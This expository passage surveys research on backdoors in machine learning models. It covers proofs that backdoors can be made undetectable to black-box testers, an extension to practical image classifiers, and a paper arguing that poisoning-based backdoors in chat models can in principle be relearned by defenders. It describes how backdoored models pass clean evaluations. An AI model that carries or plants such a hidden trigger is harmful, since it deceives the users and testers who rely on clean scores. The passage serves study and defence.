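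Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that an attacker can make a backdoor undetectable to anyone who can only send inputs and read the outputs. Even a tester who could also query the original model could not feasibly find an input on which the two differ, so every clean score would match the original's. For certain simple classifiers, they prove that a tester who has the weights and the training data still cannot find the backdoor. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend this kind of guarantee to trained image classifiers of the kind used in practice. Their poisoned classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 points of clean accuracy, so a user who had the original might notice the drop.

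The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, some of which underlie modern cryptography, are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. They also assume that the tester has limited computing power and that the attacker controls the training or the finished weights. The results concern classifiers, and they show that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has used one.

An attacker who can only tamper with the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training has to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule too. Any rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to plant. The paper's experiments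 on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. But the defender needs the model's weights and inputs already marked as triggers or not, which a user who has seen only good clean scores does not have. The proof also covers only reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.
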